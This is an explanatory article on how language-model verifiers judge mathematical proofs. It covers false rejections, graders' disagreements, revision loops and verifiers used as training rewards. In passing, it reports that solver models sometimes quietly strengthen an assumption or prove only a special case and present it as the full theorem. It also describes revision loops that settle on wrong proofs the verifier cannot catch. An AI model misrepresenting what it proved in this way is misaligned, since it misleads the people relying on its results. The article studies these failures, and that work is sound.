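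Sun gives no prices, but the method is probably expensive, since the model writes a long derivation for every step, searches the literature and returns to unresolved steps several times. Requiring a justification for every step can also make a short proof much longer. In Theoria's example, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes 16 steps. At one of them, a judge objected because the chain had shortened the label of an assumption, and another part of the system had to overrule the objection.

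The listing for the obligation method at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning gives neither costs nor rates of translation error. The evidence behind the three methods also differs in size and in how many correct proofs it includes:

| Method | Test collection | Size | Correct proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules | Hard2Verify | 200 solutions | 42 |
| Modules | ArxivMathGradingBench | 100 papers | none |
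| Modules | FirstProofGradingBench | 16 proofs | 3 |
| Derivation of every step | Sun's research-level proofs | 21 proofs | 11 |
| List of obligations | IMO-GradingBench | 50 and 300 solutions | about half of the 50; not stated for the 300 |

The most likely error under a strict standard is rejecting a correct proof, and the tests on research mathematics include only 14 correct proofs. Sun's method was tested on 11 of them and rejected three. The other three are in FirstProofGradingBench, and they are too few to estimate how often the modules would reject a correct proof.

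## Which correct proofs are lost, and which wrong ones still pass?

The false-rejection rates reported so far were calculated by treating the human labels as correct. For strong verifiers, this overstates how many correct proofs are lost, because many of the rejected proofs labeled "correct" contain real errors that the graders missed. Some wrong proofs also pass because the verifier detects a serious error but classifies it as minor.

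### Rejections that turned out to be right

Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs from IMO-GradingBench that human graders had given full marks but the progressive method had rejected. They sorted the objections by whether the model had found a critical error, found a minor, easily fixed fault, or misunderstood something.

| Objection | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
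| Baseless | 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Minor fault | 1 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Critical error | 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| All rejections reviewed | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

Two of GPT-5's 20 objections were baseless, compared with 18 of 20 for the small Qwen model. With samples this small, GPT-5's true share of baseless objections could be between about 1% and 32%, but the gap between the two models is too large to attribute to chance.

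One of the mislabelled proofs is about perfect powers, which are numbers such as 8 = 2³ and 36 = 6². Let *A*ₙ be the number of perfect powers up to *n*. The task was to prove that *A*ₙ divides *n* + 2024 for infinitely many *n*. The proof went like this:

1. Take the 2*m* − 1 whole numbers from (*m* − 1)² to *m*² − 1.
2. If *m* is large enough, the first of them is the only perfect power. So *A*ₙ has the same value, *k*, for all of them.
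3. If *m* is large enough, *k* is smaller than 2*m* − 1.
4. Any *k* consecutive whole numbers include one that leaves the required remainder when divided by *k*. So *k* divides *n* + 2024 for some *n* in this range.
5. Each large *m* gives a different *n*, so there are infinitely many.

Step 2 is false. For example, 10³ = 1,000 lies between 31² = 961 and 32² = 1,024, and the cube of any whole number that is not itself a square also lies strictly between two consecutive squares. A cube *x*³ lies between (*m* − 1)² and *m*² only if *x* lies between (*m* − 1)^(2/3) and *m*^(2/3). The distance between these two bounds shrinks towards zero as *m* grows. The error in the proof is to infer that eventually no whole number fits between them. A short interval can still contain a whole number. For *m* = 32, the interval runs from 9.87 to 10.08 and contains 10. GPT-5-mini objected to this inference,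 which the human graders had given full marks.

The proof as written relies on a false claim, but it can be repaired in a few lines because it needs empty gaps only for infinitely many *m*, not for every large *m*. Up to one million, there are 999 gaps between consecutive squares but only 111 perfect powers that are not squares, so at least 888 gaps are empty. The estimate behind step 3 is enough to show that there are infinitely many empty gaps.

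### What the review does to the measured cost

On all 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench, the progressive method with GPT-5-mini retained 85.0% of the proofs labelled correct. If the 20 rejections in the review are typical, half of the lost proofs had critical errors and were not correct at all. Leaving them out gives a retention rate of

0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.15 × 10/20) = 91.9%.

If proofs with minor faults should also be rejected, retention rises to 0.85 ÷ (0.85 + 0.15 × 4/20) = 96.6%. The apparent loss of 15% of correct proofs therefore falls to 8% under the looser standard, or 3% under this stricter one.

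This correction covers only proofs that the verifier rejected. The graders may also have overlooked errors in proofs that it accepted, which the benchmark would then count as correct proofs retained rather than false acceptances. Relabelling any such proofs would lower the detection rate and the reliability. The review by Huang and colleagues is therefore evidence that strong models lose fewer correct proofs than the benchmark suggests, but not that the proofs they accept are more reliable.

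The reviewers had also proposed the method, and every overlooked error they confirmed made it look better, but they published the cases so others can check them. Nie and colleagues' corrections to the Hard2Verify labels are separate evidence that careful graders miss errors.

At least one of the published judgments is mistaken in the other direction. The problem concerns 120 students, each of whom "loves" some of the students, possibly including themselves. A function *f* maps any set of students to the set of everyone they love. The proof picks out a core group that *f* leaves unchanged and claims that each student in it loves exactly one person. Qwen3-30B-A3B flagged this claim as unjustified, but Huang and colleagues attributed the objection to a misunderstanding and called the proof correct.

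The objection is sound. Suppose student 1 loves only student 2, student 2 loves both of them, and nobody else loves anyone. Then *f* leaves the pair {1, 2} unchanged, so both students are in the core, but student 2 loves two people. By the proof's reasoning, repeatedly applying *f* within this core could produce at most two different sets, but starting from {1} gives three different sets, {1}, {2} and {1, 2}. The count of 18 baseless objections may therefore be slightly too high.

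### Baseless objections, slips and missing detail

Baseless objections come from misreading the proof or the problem. A stronger model raises fewer of them, and a second check can catch some of the rest.

A slip is a real mistake that does not affect the main idea. Another problem in the review asked for a proof that some pair of polynomials, one of degree at least 2024, satisfies a certain equation. The proof builds the pair by applying the function *S*(*y*) = *y*²/4 − 1 to itself ten times. But the construction requires *S*(*y*) = *y*²/4 + 3, so the resulting polynomials do not satisfy the equation. Changing the −1 to +3 repairs the proof.

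GPT-5-mini labeled this error fatal, while Huang and colleagues called it a typo. Both views have some merit, since the final formula is wrong but the method is sound. A yes-or-no filter can only accept or reject such a proof, and neither is a good result. It would be more useful to return the proof to the solver with the objection attached, although revising a proof to satisfy a grader can introduce new errors.

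Although GPT-5 was told to excuse small errors, it rejected nine of the 20 proofs for faults that the reviewers considered minor. Giving a model this instruction evidently doesn't ensure that it will agree with reviewers about which errors are small.

Other rejections come from a disagreement about how much a proof has to explain, rather than from a mistake. For example, Sun's method rejected a correct proof because the proof never stated that a group was linear. A specialist would not have asked for the extra sentence, but a student might need it. Neither a stronger model nor a second check can decide how much explanation is enough unless someone specifies the intended reader.

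### Where human graders draw the line

Human graders also disagree about these cases. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025), five experts with competition experience graded 435 model-written proofs. They used a marking scheme for each problem and agreed beforehand on how to handle difficult cases. More than one expert graded 41% of the proofs, and their grades for 87.5% of these were within one point of each other on a scale from 0 to 7.

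In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two annotators graded 48 solutions on the same scale. Their grades differed by at most one point on 85% of the solutions and were identical on 58%.

When only full marks count as correct, as in Huang and colleagues' test, two graders who give the same proof 6 and 7 out of 7 disagree about whether it is correct, even though their scores differ by only one point.

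Errors in the labels could explain a substantial part of the 8.3% of proofs labelled correct that GPT-5-mini rejects in a single check. Ospanov and colleagues report that graders in the Open Proof Corpus, a large study of model-written proofs, agree about 90.4% of the time when they judge only whether a proof is correct. If each proof has one true label and two graders err independently at the same rate *e*, they disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). A disagreement rate of 9.6% then implies an error rate of about 5%.

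Some of this disagreement comes from overlooked errors and some from different standards. The effect of standards is easier to see in experiments with models, where researchers can change only the standard. Ma and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the same proofs and marking schemes with three sets of instructions. With flexible instructions, its grades matched the experts' on average. With strict instructions they were 0.3 points lower, and with minimal instructions 0.2 points higher.

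Replacing the experts' marking scheme with another one for the same problem moved o3's grades further from the experts'. So a verifier can score worse on a benchmark because it applies a different standard, even if it finds just as many errors.

### Errors planted in correct proofs

To find out which errors models miss, Ospanov and colleagues started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them. Each error was meant to cost a chosen number of points under the marking scheme. The 48 resulting solutions contain 71 errors:

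- 27 logical gaps
- 18 misapplied theorems
- 12 conceptual errors, such as a wrong construction
- 8 slips in calculation
- 6 incomplete justifications

Twenty models then graded the solutions with access to the reference solution and marking scheme. Eighteen of them gave grades that were too high on average. GPT-5 gave about one point too many, Gemini 3 Pro 1.4 and GPT-4o, an older model, 3.1. The two annotators scored 0.76 on a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and none of the models reached 0.70 with ordinary grading methods.

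One reason models graded too generously was that they judged each item on the marking scheme separately. A solution to the sixth problem defined a graph incorrectly and then applied Hall's theorem, a result about matching people to objects, to it. Because the graph was wrong, the later steps proved nothing, and the human grade was 0. Gemini 3 Pro deducted points for the faulty definition but gave full credit for steps that depended on it. Its grades averaged 5.25 over 16 attempts.

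One solution to the fifth problem had an off-by-one index error that broke the step relying on the induction hypothesis. In one of 16 grading attempts, Gemini 3 Pro identified the error but called it a typo. It gave the solution 7 points in all 16 attempts, while the human grade was 5.

A pessimistic filter that requires full marks from every check would have rejected the solution with the faulty graph, despite its generous grades, but accepted the one with the wrong index. More checks of the same kind would probably not have caught the wrong index. High average grades for wrong proofs therefore don't necessarily lead to false acceptances.

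Gemini 3 Pro's 16 attempts agreed with one another on 38 of the 48 solutions. A single attempt matched the human grade 36% of the time, and a majority vote of 16 did so 34% of the time. The researchers had set the model's randomness very low, which makes repeated answers more alike than in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Still, the model misjudged how serious an error was in the two cases, which suggests a cause that more randomness alone might not remove.

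Planted errors also differ from those models make on their own. A proof with a planted error is adapted from a correct solution, so it follows the right outline and cites the right theorems. A model's own failed attempt may go wrong in more obvious ways.

### Serious errors treated as omissions

Graders make some of the same misjudgments on errors that nobody planted. Ma and colleagues used their experiments to build ProofGrader, which runs o3 five times with a reference solution and a marking scheme and combines the five grades. The proofs came from o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

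The researchers inspected 50 solutions on which at least two of the five runs had missed the expert grade by two points or more. Grades that were too high (10.8%) were about as common as grades that were too low (12.2%).

The high grades often went to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated techniques, even if their central claims were false. ProofGrader also often treated fatal errors as minor gaps in justification. One such error was a broken reduction, in which a proof replaces the problem with a simpler one that does not imply the original. If the proof then solves the simpler problem correctly, the error can look like a missing explanation.

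ProofGrader gave the low grades because it penalized early missteps in otherwise correct proofs, deducted points twice for the same flaw, or required justification for trivial steps. Counting a flaw twice doesn't affect a filter that only accepts or rejects, but requiring too much detail can make it reject a correct proof.

The same grader thus makes both kinds of mistake about severity. If asked to be stricter, it might catch more broken reductions, but it would probably also object to more trivial omissions.

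### Does a reference solution help?

A verifier can compare a proof with a reference solution and use a marking scheme to see which steps matter. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, o3's grades were off by 1.7 points on average without either. The error fell to 1.3 points with a reference solution, 1.1 with a marking scheme and just under 1.0 with both.

The extra material corrected mistakes in both directions. Without it, o3 scored the weakest proofs, those the experts had given 0 to 2 points, an average of 1.7 points too high. It also scored good proofs 0.8 points lower than it did with the material.

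In the planted-error study, by contrast, 11 of 14 models graded too harshly on average without the extra material, and most graded too generously with it. The next table shows how far the average grade was above or below the human one for the two models that both studies tested in both conditions.

| Study | Model | Without reference and scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-5 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
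| Ospanov and colleagues | GPT-5 | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o | +2.6 | +1.8 |
| Ospanov and colleagues | GPT-4o | +0.8 | +3.1 |

The origin of the proofs probably explains much of the difference. The planted errors are in text that closely follows the reference solution, so a model that looks for the expected steps will find those steps. Proofs that models write from scratch often take a different approach or are incomplete, and a reference solution makes this easier to see.

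One geometry solution shows how strong the effect can be. The human grade was 2. Without the reference and grading scheme, Kimi-K2.5 gave it an average of 1.94 over 16 attempts, and in a typical attempt it listed four serious errors. With the reference and scheme, it gave the solution 7 points every time. The scheme included credit for proving that a certain point is the centre of a circle, and the model awarded it, although it had objected to the argument for this step when grading without the scheme.

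Even so, the models agreed with human graders somewhat better on average when they had the reference and marking scheme. The main exceptions were smaller or weaker models, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, which did better without them. Ospanov and colleagues think these models match a proof to the items on the scheme instead of following the argument. A marking scheme may therefore be a poor aid for smaller or weaker verifiers.

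For a new research problem there is usually no reference solution, so this remedy is mostly limited to competitions, training and benchmarks.

### Checking the objections again

A second check can recover correct proofs only if the first objection was unjustified. The review of GPT-5-mini's rejections gives a rough upper limit on the benefit. If a perfect second check dismissed every baseless objection, measured retention would rise by 15% × 4/20, from 85% to 88%. If it also accepted proofs with only minor faults, retention would reach 92.5%. It should not recover the remaining 7.5%, because those proofs have critical errors.

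For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a perfect second check would dismiss 18 of 20 objections. But if the same small model checks its own objections, it may repeat the errors that led to them, so the verifiers that most need a second check may be the least able to perform it.

How a system asks for the second check also seems to matter. Ma and colleagues had models grade a proof, criticize their own assessment and then give a final grade. This reduced o3's average error only from 1.11 to 1.06 points and slightly increased the error of the smaller o4-mini. In another design, the model first gave a yes-or-no verdict with a list of errors and then used both to choose a grade. That helped o4-mini but made o3's grading worse.

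Nie and colleagues had more success with follow-up checks of each proposed error. Their test measured how many wrong solutions the system rejected, not how close its grades were, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, it may be easier for a model to check one proposed error than to reconsider its whole assessment.

A second check can also do harm by dismissing a valid objection. Gemini 3 Pro did this within a single response, flagging the wrong index and then calling it a typo. To make such dismissals less likely, Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a separate argument for each grade from 0 to 7 and then assess how strong each argument was. Their system, MABGrader, runs more checks on the grades that look most promising. It reduced Gemini 3 Pro's average excess from 1.4 points to 0.3.

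For the solution with the wrong index, the model rated the arguments for 5 points and for 7 points equally convincing. MABGrader breaks ties toward the lower grade, so it gave 5, which matched the human grade. This rule is pessimistic in the same way as a veto and has a similar drawback, since Qwen3.5-27B went from grading 1.8 points too high to 1.0 point too low. MABGrader also needs a reference solution.

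### Verifiers from different model families

Using a different model as the verifier might help if models are too lenient with their own mistakes. Ma and colleagues tested this by having three models each grade proofs written by all three. Each grader had the reference solution and marking scheme. The table shows how far each grader's average grade was above or below the experts' grade.

| Grader | Proofs by o3 | Proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proofs by DeepSeek-R1 |
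|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

Each model's grading errors were largest on its own proofs. Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 scored their own proofs too high, while o3 scored its own too low.

These averages mix several effects. DeepSeek-R1 is a lenient grader overall, and all three graders were generous to Gemini's proofs. After adjusting for each grader's overall leniency and for how generously the three graders together scored each solver, every model still gave its own proofs 0.2 to 0.4 points more than expected. Even o3, which graded its own proofs harshly, was less harsh than those two factors would predict. With only three models, this is weak evidence of a modest bias towards a model's own proofs.

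The choice of grader made a larger difference. On Gemini's proofs, replacing Gemini with o3 as the grader cut the average excess by 1.1 points, but replacing it with DeepSeek-R1 cut it by only 0.5. Of the three graders, o3 was the most accurate on every solver's proofs, including its own. With only one verifier, accuracy may therefore matter more than choosing a model from a different family than the solver.

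Adding a verifier from a different model family can catch errors that the first family always misses, although the earlier experiments on correlated judges suggest that the benefit is smaller than the number of models implies. A model like Qwen3-30B-A3B would add some independence to a panel with GPT-5, but most of Qwen's objections to proofs labelled correct would be baseless. A developer can check for this beforehand by having mathematicians review a sample of the candidate model's objections to proofs that the existing panel accepts.

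## What happens when a solver revises until the filter accepts?

Most of the experiments so far used fixed collections of proofs, but a solving system usually sends a rejected proof back to the solver with the objections, and the solver writes a new version for the verifier to check. Revision lets these systems solve many more problems. It can also weaken the filter, because each revision removes errors that the verifier can find and may leave the ones it can't.

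### The loop

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a loop that other researchers have since copied and tested. (This is a different Huang from the one who proposed pessimistic verification.) One model plays every role:

1. The solver writes a solution. Its instructions put rigor above reaching an answer. If it can't find a full solution, it should present only partial results that it can prove.
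2. The solver reviews and improves its own draft. This gives it a second allowance of reasoning tokens, since Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its limit of 32,768 on the first draft.
3. The verifier goes through the solution step by step and writes a report. The report lists critical errors, such as a false calculation, and justification gaps, where a claim may be true but the argument for it is incomplete. After a gap, the verifier assumes the claim and goes on checking.
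4. As an option, the model reviews the report and deletes unfounded objections.
5. The solver revises the solution and returns it to step 3. If it disagrees with an objection, it can reword the passage to prevent the misunderstanding.
6. The system accepts a solution that passes five checks. It gives up on one that keeps having critical errors or major gaps.

The whole procedure can run many times, one after another or in parallel, until some run produces an accepted solution.

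The acceptance rule is a veto over five checks of the whole proof. Other loops are stricter, such as one described in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) that starts with 128 proofs and checks each 64 times. It then revises the 32 best proofs, using eight reviews of each, chosen mainly from the harshest. The loop ends after eight rounds or when the average score reaches 0.99999. A single score of 0.5 among 64 would lower a proof's average to 0.992, so this threshold works as a veto. The settings come from *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which trains a model to refine its proofs until it can't find or fix any more problems.

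### What revision gains

Huang and Yang's loop solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5. MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, had each of the same models write 32 solutions per problem and choose the best. The chosen solutions scored between 21% and 38%. The comparison probably overstates the loop's advantage, because the loop could restart many times and so use more computation. In the first experiments, the solver also received hints to use induction on one problem and coordinates on another, though later runs solved both without hints by using more computation.

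MathArena also ran the published code on a 2025 competition for university students. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the loop and 57.7% without it. This result is better evidence because Huang and Yang neither ran nor graded the test.

Huang and colleagues built a similar loop to test whether the kind of verifier matters. They had Gemini 3 Pro attempt the 2025 Olympiad problems in three ways: from a direct request, in a loop with twelve repeated checks of the whole proof, and in a loop with up to four passes of progressive checks. They graded the final proofs by hand.

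| | Direct answer | Loop, 12 repeated checks | Loop, progressive checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Problem 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Problem 3 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Problem 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Problem 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Problem 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 42 | 13 | 17 | 22 |
| Weighted tokens | 129,000 | 1,310,000 | 985,000 |

The progressive loop scored five points more than the loop with repeated checks and used a quarter fewer tokens. But four of the five points come from Problem 1, and the table has only one proof per problem and method, so chance could explain most of the lead. Both loops used eight to ten times as many tokens as the direct answers, and the table doesn't show how well several direct attempts would have scored with the same number of tokens. Only one of the 12 proofs from the loops earned full marks.

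A second test used MathArena's Apex 2025 collection, 12 competition problems chosen to be harder than the Olympiad average. Huang and colleagues ran each setting three times and plotted accuracy against tokens. Accuracy rose clearly over the rounds in every setting, and the progressive loop used fewer tokens to achieve this. With only 12 problems, each one accounts for more than eight percentage points of accuracy. The test also checked only final answers against a key, so it can't show whether the revised arguments were sound.

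In a larger example, NVIDIA's olympiad system accepted proofs for 13 of its 30 practice problems before any revision, 23 after one round and 25 after five. Generating more first drafts would probably not have had the same effect. When Moshkov and colleagues doubled the number of drafts from one model from 128 to 256, the number of problems with an accepted proof rose only from 13 to 14, even under a more lenient rule.

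### When the rejected proof was correct

Huang and colleagues saw some correct Apex solutions turn into wrong ones during revision. This can happen whenever the verifier rejects a correct proof and the solver tries to satisfy the objection.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, work out when another revision is worth the risk. Let *α* be the chance that a revision corrects a wrong solution, and *β* the chance that it damages a correct one. If the current solution is correct with probability *q*, one more revision changes that probability by

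(1 − *q*) × *α* − *q* × *β*.

Revision makes a solution more likely to be correct only if *q*, the probability that it is already correct, is below *α* ÷ (*α* + *β*), where *α* is the share of wrong solutions that revision repairs and *β* is the share of correct ones it damages. If *α* is 20% and *β* is 10%, for instance, the system should stop revising once a solution is more than 67% likely to be correct.

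The strictness of the filter affects *q*, because a stricter filter sends more correct proofs back for revision. Take the earlier example in which 30% of the candidates are correct and GPT-5-mini checks each one once. Only about 5% of the proofs it rejects are correct, so revising them makes sense unless revision damages correct proofs nearly 19 times as often as it repairs wrong ones. NVIDIA's much stricter panel of 16 judgments rejected 275 proofs in the audit, of which 100 (36%) were correct. Revising all 275 would do more harm than good if *β* were more than 1.75 times *α*. The share of correct proofs among those rejected may be lower in everyday use.

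A system can limit the damage by keeping the old version, as NVIDIA's does. A revised proof then has to outrank the old one or win unanimous approval. Wu and colleagues similarly propose replacing the current solution only if the new one does better by a sufficient margin.

They also tested a stopping rule based on the formula. In a stress test with grade-school word problems, the rule averaged 0.72 revisions, and the share of correct solutions was 60.6 percentage points higher than with always revising five times. Most proof systems already stop when a proof passes, so they would gain less from the rule. But in the worst case that Wu and colleagues measured, revision made about 94% of correct solutions incorrect.

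Their model also relates the share of solutions that pass a check to the share that are correct. In the notation of the earlier sections, where *a* and *b* are the chances that a correct and a wrong proof pass, and with *Q* for the share that are correct, the share that pass is

*b* + (*a* − *b*) × *Q*.

As long as *a* and *b* stay fixed and *a* is larger than *b*, the share of proofs accepted and the share that are correct rise and fall together. Acceptances can increase while correctness declines only if the verifier's error rates change. Revision can change these rates, because a wrong proof that has been through several rounds no longer contains the errors that the verifier noticed.

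### The Cognitive Well

Suppose a proof has two errors, one that the verifier usually finds and one that it never finds. Without revision, the filter would usually reject this proof. If the solver can revise, it repairs the first error, and the filter then accepts a proof that is still wrong.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Cognitive Well" for a loop that settles on a wrong solution which both the solver and the verifier treat as basically correct. The result is a false acceptance. The paper distinguishes this from a plateau, where the verifier keeps objecting and the solver makes no progress, which wastes computation.

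Their main example is a test by Luong and colleagues on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, a set of 30 hard olympiad-style problems. For 28 of the 30, Huang and Yang's loop returned a solution that had received full marks in all five checks. According to a grader that had reference solutions, most of these solutions were completely wrong. Human experts gave the loop 24% of the available points.

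Revision may not be the only cause. In that test, the loop could restart up to 100 times on each problem, and searching through many candidates produces false acceptances even without revision. When Dang and colleagues graded a single run of the same loop, it accepted 14 correct solutions and one wrong one and didn't finish the other 15 problems. Those are presumably the problems the model finds hardest, so a system that keeps restarting on them until something passes will collect mostly wrong proofs.

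The wrong solution in that run exposed a loophole in the instructions. The problem asks for all functions *f* from positive numbers to positive numbers that satisfy

*y* × *f*(*y* × *f*(*x*) + 1) = *f*(1/*x* + *f*(*y*)).

The solver proved that *f*(*x*) = 1/*x* is the only possibility among functions that never take the same value twice, and acknowledged that it couldn't rule out other functions. Its instructions encourage such honesty about partial results. The verifier's instructions are to look for errors in the steps, and the steps were correct, so it could approve a solution that didn't solve the problem.

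To test this explanation, Dang and colleagues ran the verifier 20 more times on the same text, and it accepted the solution six times. After they deleted the admission that the proof was incomplete, the verifier accepted the solution in none of 20 runs. Apparently the admission led the verifier to check only the partial results.

If a proof has a 30% chance of passing one check, its chance of passing five in a row is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. A loop that tries many versions of many solutions can still produce a result this unlikely. More checks would have stopped this proof, and so would an explicit instruction to confirm that the solution answers the question. Huang and colleagues include such an instruction when they check a whole proof.

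A solver can also change the problem slightly and prove the new version without saying so. *QED* (2026), on a system for open research problems, reports that models sometimes strengthened an assumption, for instance, or proved a special case and presented it as the theorem. Every step of such a proof may be correct. In the same system, a single verifier missed critical issues when it had to check the problem statement, the citations, the structure and every step at once.

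Some wrong proofs survive any number of checks. Moshkov and colleagues ran their search four times on the 30 practice problems, once with each of three models and once with all three together. A separate jury of AI models then scored the accepted proofs from 0 to 7. Grouping their results by the round in which the search accepted each proof gives this table:

| Round of acceptance | Proofs accepted | Average jury score |
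|---|---|---|
| 1 (no revision yet) | 35 | 6.9 |
| 2 to 5 | 49 | 6.7 |
| 6 to 8 | 8 | 4.9 |

Five of the last eight proofs earned full marks, and the other three got 3, 1 and 0 points. The proof with 0 points was the last one accepted in the run with all three models. It relied on a symmetry that doesn't hold, and a counterexample refutes its answer, yet each of the three models gave it a perfect score in all eight judgments.

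The decline is consistent with revision selecting for errors the verifier fails to detect. But the late proofs also come from the hardest problems, where correct proofs are rare, so reliability would fall even without this selection effect. The numbers are too small to tell these explanations apart.

The system's result at the 2026 Olympiad is more encouraging for strict rules. It found an acceptable proof for four problems, and all four earned full marks. For the other two, it found none before time ran out and submitted its highest-ranked proofs, which earned one point each. Both the search verifier and the jury had scored those two proofs too high, by about two points in total, which Moshkov and colleagues call a shared blind spot of model-based verification. Despite the inflated averages, the requirement of 16 perfect scores kept the system from accepting either proof.

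### Testing the doubtful lemma on its own

Dang and colleagues suspect that a plausible proof biases the model that has to judge its weakest step. Their remedy is to take that step out of the proof and treat it as a new problem:

1. Four solvers attempt the problem, and a separate call grades each attempt under instructions to presume it guilty until proven innocent. The system accepts a solution that gets 7 out of 7 in three independent gradings.
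2. If none does, the model looks for the unproven claims on which the best attempts depend. It writes up to three of them as conjectures, along with the negation of each. Both statements must make sense to someone who has never seen the original problem.
3. New solvers receive only a conjecture or only its negation and try to prove it.
4. If the system accepts a proof of one and not of the other, it stores the proven statement. If it accepts both or neither, it records the conjecture as undecided.
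5. New solvers return to the original problem with the stored statements in view. One solver starts without them, in case they point in the wrong direction. Steps 2 to 5 can repeat up to three times.

The flawed proof about perfect powers from the previous section, for example, depends on the claim that, from some point on, no perfect power lies strictly between two consecutive squares. The surrounding calculation makes the claim look plausible, but a solver that sees only the claim's negation can easily prove that negation, since infinitely many cubes lie in such gaps. The next attempt at the original problem can then avoid the claim.

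Trying to prove both a lemma and its negation protects against a verifier that approves too easily. A false lemma then enters the memory only if the system accepts a wrong proof of it and accepts no proof of its negation.

Like NVIDIA's team, Dang and colleagues chose a strict grader and tolerate its false rejections. On IMO-GradingBench, the grader gave 6 or 7 points to 17% of the solutions that humans had scored 5 or lower, and 5 or fewer to 26% of those that humans had scored 6 or 7. When they showed it three attempts from their pipeline for comparison, its grades agreed much better with the human ones, but it accepted 27% of the weaker solutions. The version without those attempts worked better in the loop, so agreement with human grades is a poor guide to how useful a verifier is there.

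### Scores, costs and ablations

On the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, the pipeline earned 87.6% of the points with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $9 per problem. Huang and Yang's loop earned 24% with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Dang and colleagues estimate that it costs about $372 per problem if it makes 100 attempts. When the pipeline also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, it cost at most $41 per problem, and experts gave it more than twice as many points as the loop. The pipeline also raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 24% to 86% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 15% to 67%.

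Most of these scores come from an automatic grader with access to reference solutions. Luong and colleagues, who built it, found that its grades had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with expert grades. Experts also graded one full run with each of two Gemini models and largely agreed with the grader. But the scores cover every solution the pipeline returned, including those it never accepted, so they show that the pipeline solves more problems but not how many of its accepted proofs are wrong.

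To measure the effect of the lemmas, Dang and colleagues removed the lemma stage and let the remaining loop use up to 2.1 million tokens per problem, as many as the full pipeline used on the hardest one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score fell from 55% to 34.3%. Ten repeated runs with a cheaper model imply a standard deviation of about five points between runs. If Gemini 2.5 Pro varies about as much, the 21-point drop is too large to be chance.

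This doesn't show that removing the context is what helps. Breaking a problem into lemmas could help even if the solver saw the whole proof. In the three cases that Dang and colleagues describe in detail, the extracted lemma was true and gave the solver a step it needed. In one geometry problem, a solver proved that three points lie on a line, which meant that three lines in the figure were the same line.

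In another experiment, the researchers tested the effect of the context directly. The system tried to settle each of 73 conjectures from one run twice, once alone and once with the original problem and two earlier attempts in view. It settled 30 alone (41.1%) and 25 with the context (34.2%). Dang and colleagues stress that the system failed on 20 of those 30 when given the context, but the totals imply that it settled 15 others only with the context. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about half the time, so this is weak evidence that the context does harm. Any real difference could also be due to the longer prompts, since the experiment had no neutral text of the same length for comparison.

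More rounds of lemma extraction didn't clearly help either. With Gemini 3 Flash, the pipeline scored 52% with one round, 58% with three and 48% with six. These differences could be random variation.

### Larger pools instead of more revision

A solver can also respond to a rejection by writing new solutions from scratch, uninfluenced by the verifier's earlier objections. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, write up to 200 solutions per question, check each one up to 50 times and return the one with the highest average score. This method answered eight questions correctly on a 15-question competition exam, compared with four when they chose the most common answer.

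Zhao and colleagues tested how pool size affects the verifier's choice by looking only at questions for which at least one solution in the pool had the right answer. Accuracy on those questions rose as the pool grew, even though a larger pool gives the verifier more wrong solutions to reject. Their explanation is that correct solutions vary in quality, and a larger pool is more likely to include one that is complete and clearly written, which a model can verify more easily.

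On one question, only one of the 200 solutions reached the right answer, while 124 gave the same wrong one. The correct solution scored 98%, the most common wrong answer 36% and the best-scoring wrong answer 76%. If each score is the chance of passing one check, a filter that rejects any solution failing at least one of 16 checks would accept the correct solution 72% of the time and a solution scoring 76% about 1% of the time. A correct but less clearly written solution with a 90% chance of passing each check would pass all 16 only 19% of the time. Strict filters may therefore benefit most from large pools of solutions, because they accept little except the clearest proofs.

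But the experiments compared final answers, so a solution with the right answer and a faulty argument counted as correct. Wrong proofs vary in quality too, so a larger pool is also more likely to contain a wrong proof that passes every check.

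## Can a conservative verifier serve as a training reward?

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to each problem, and a verifier gives each one a score, called its reward. Training then makes the model more likely to write solutions like those that scored above average for that problem, and less likely to write solutions like those that scored below.

A verifier's errors matter more in training than in filtering. A solving loop that ends in a Cognitive Well returns one wrong proof, but a false acceptance during training rewards the kind of reasoning that produced the proof, and the model may repeat it on thousands of other problems. A false rejection wastes a good example or makes the model less likely to use a sound method.

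### What each error does to the reward

A single check by GPT-5-mini accepts 91.7% of correct proofs and 33.9% of flawed ones. If the reward is 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for a rejected one, correct proofs average 0.917 and flawed proofs 0.339, so training favours correct proofs. The gap between these averages would shrink from 0.578 to 0.478 if either the false rejection rate or the false acceptance rate rose by ten percentage points.

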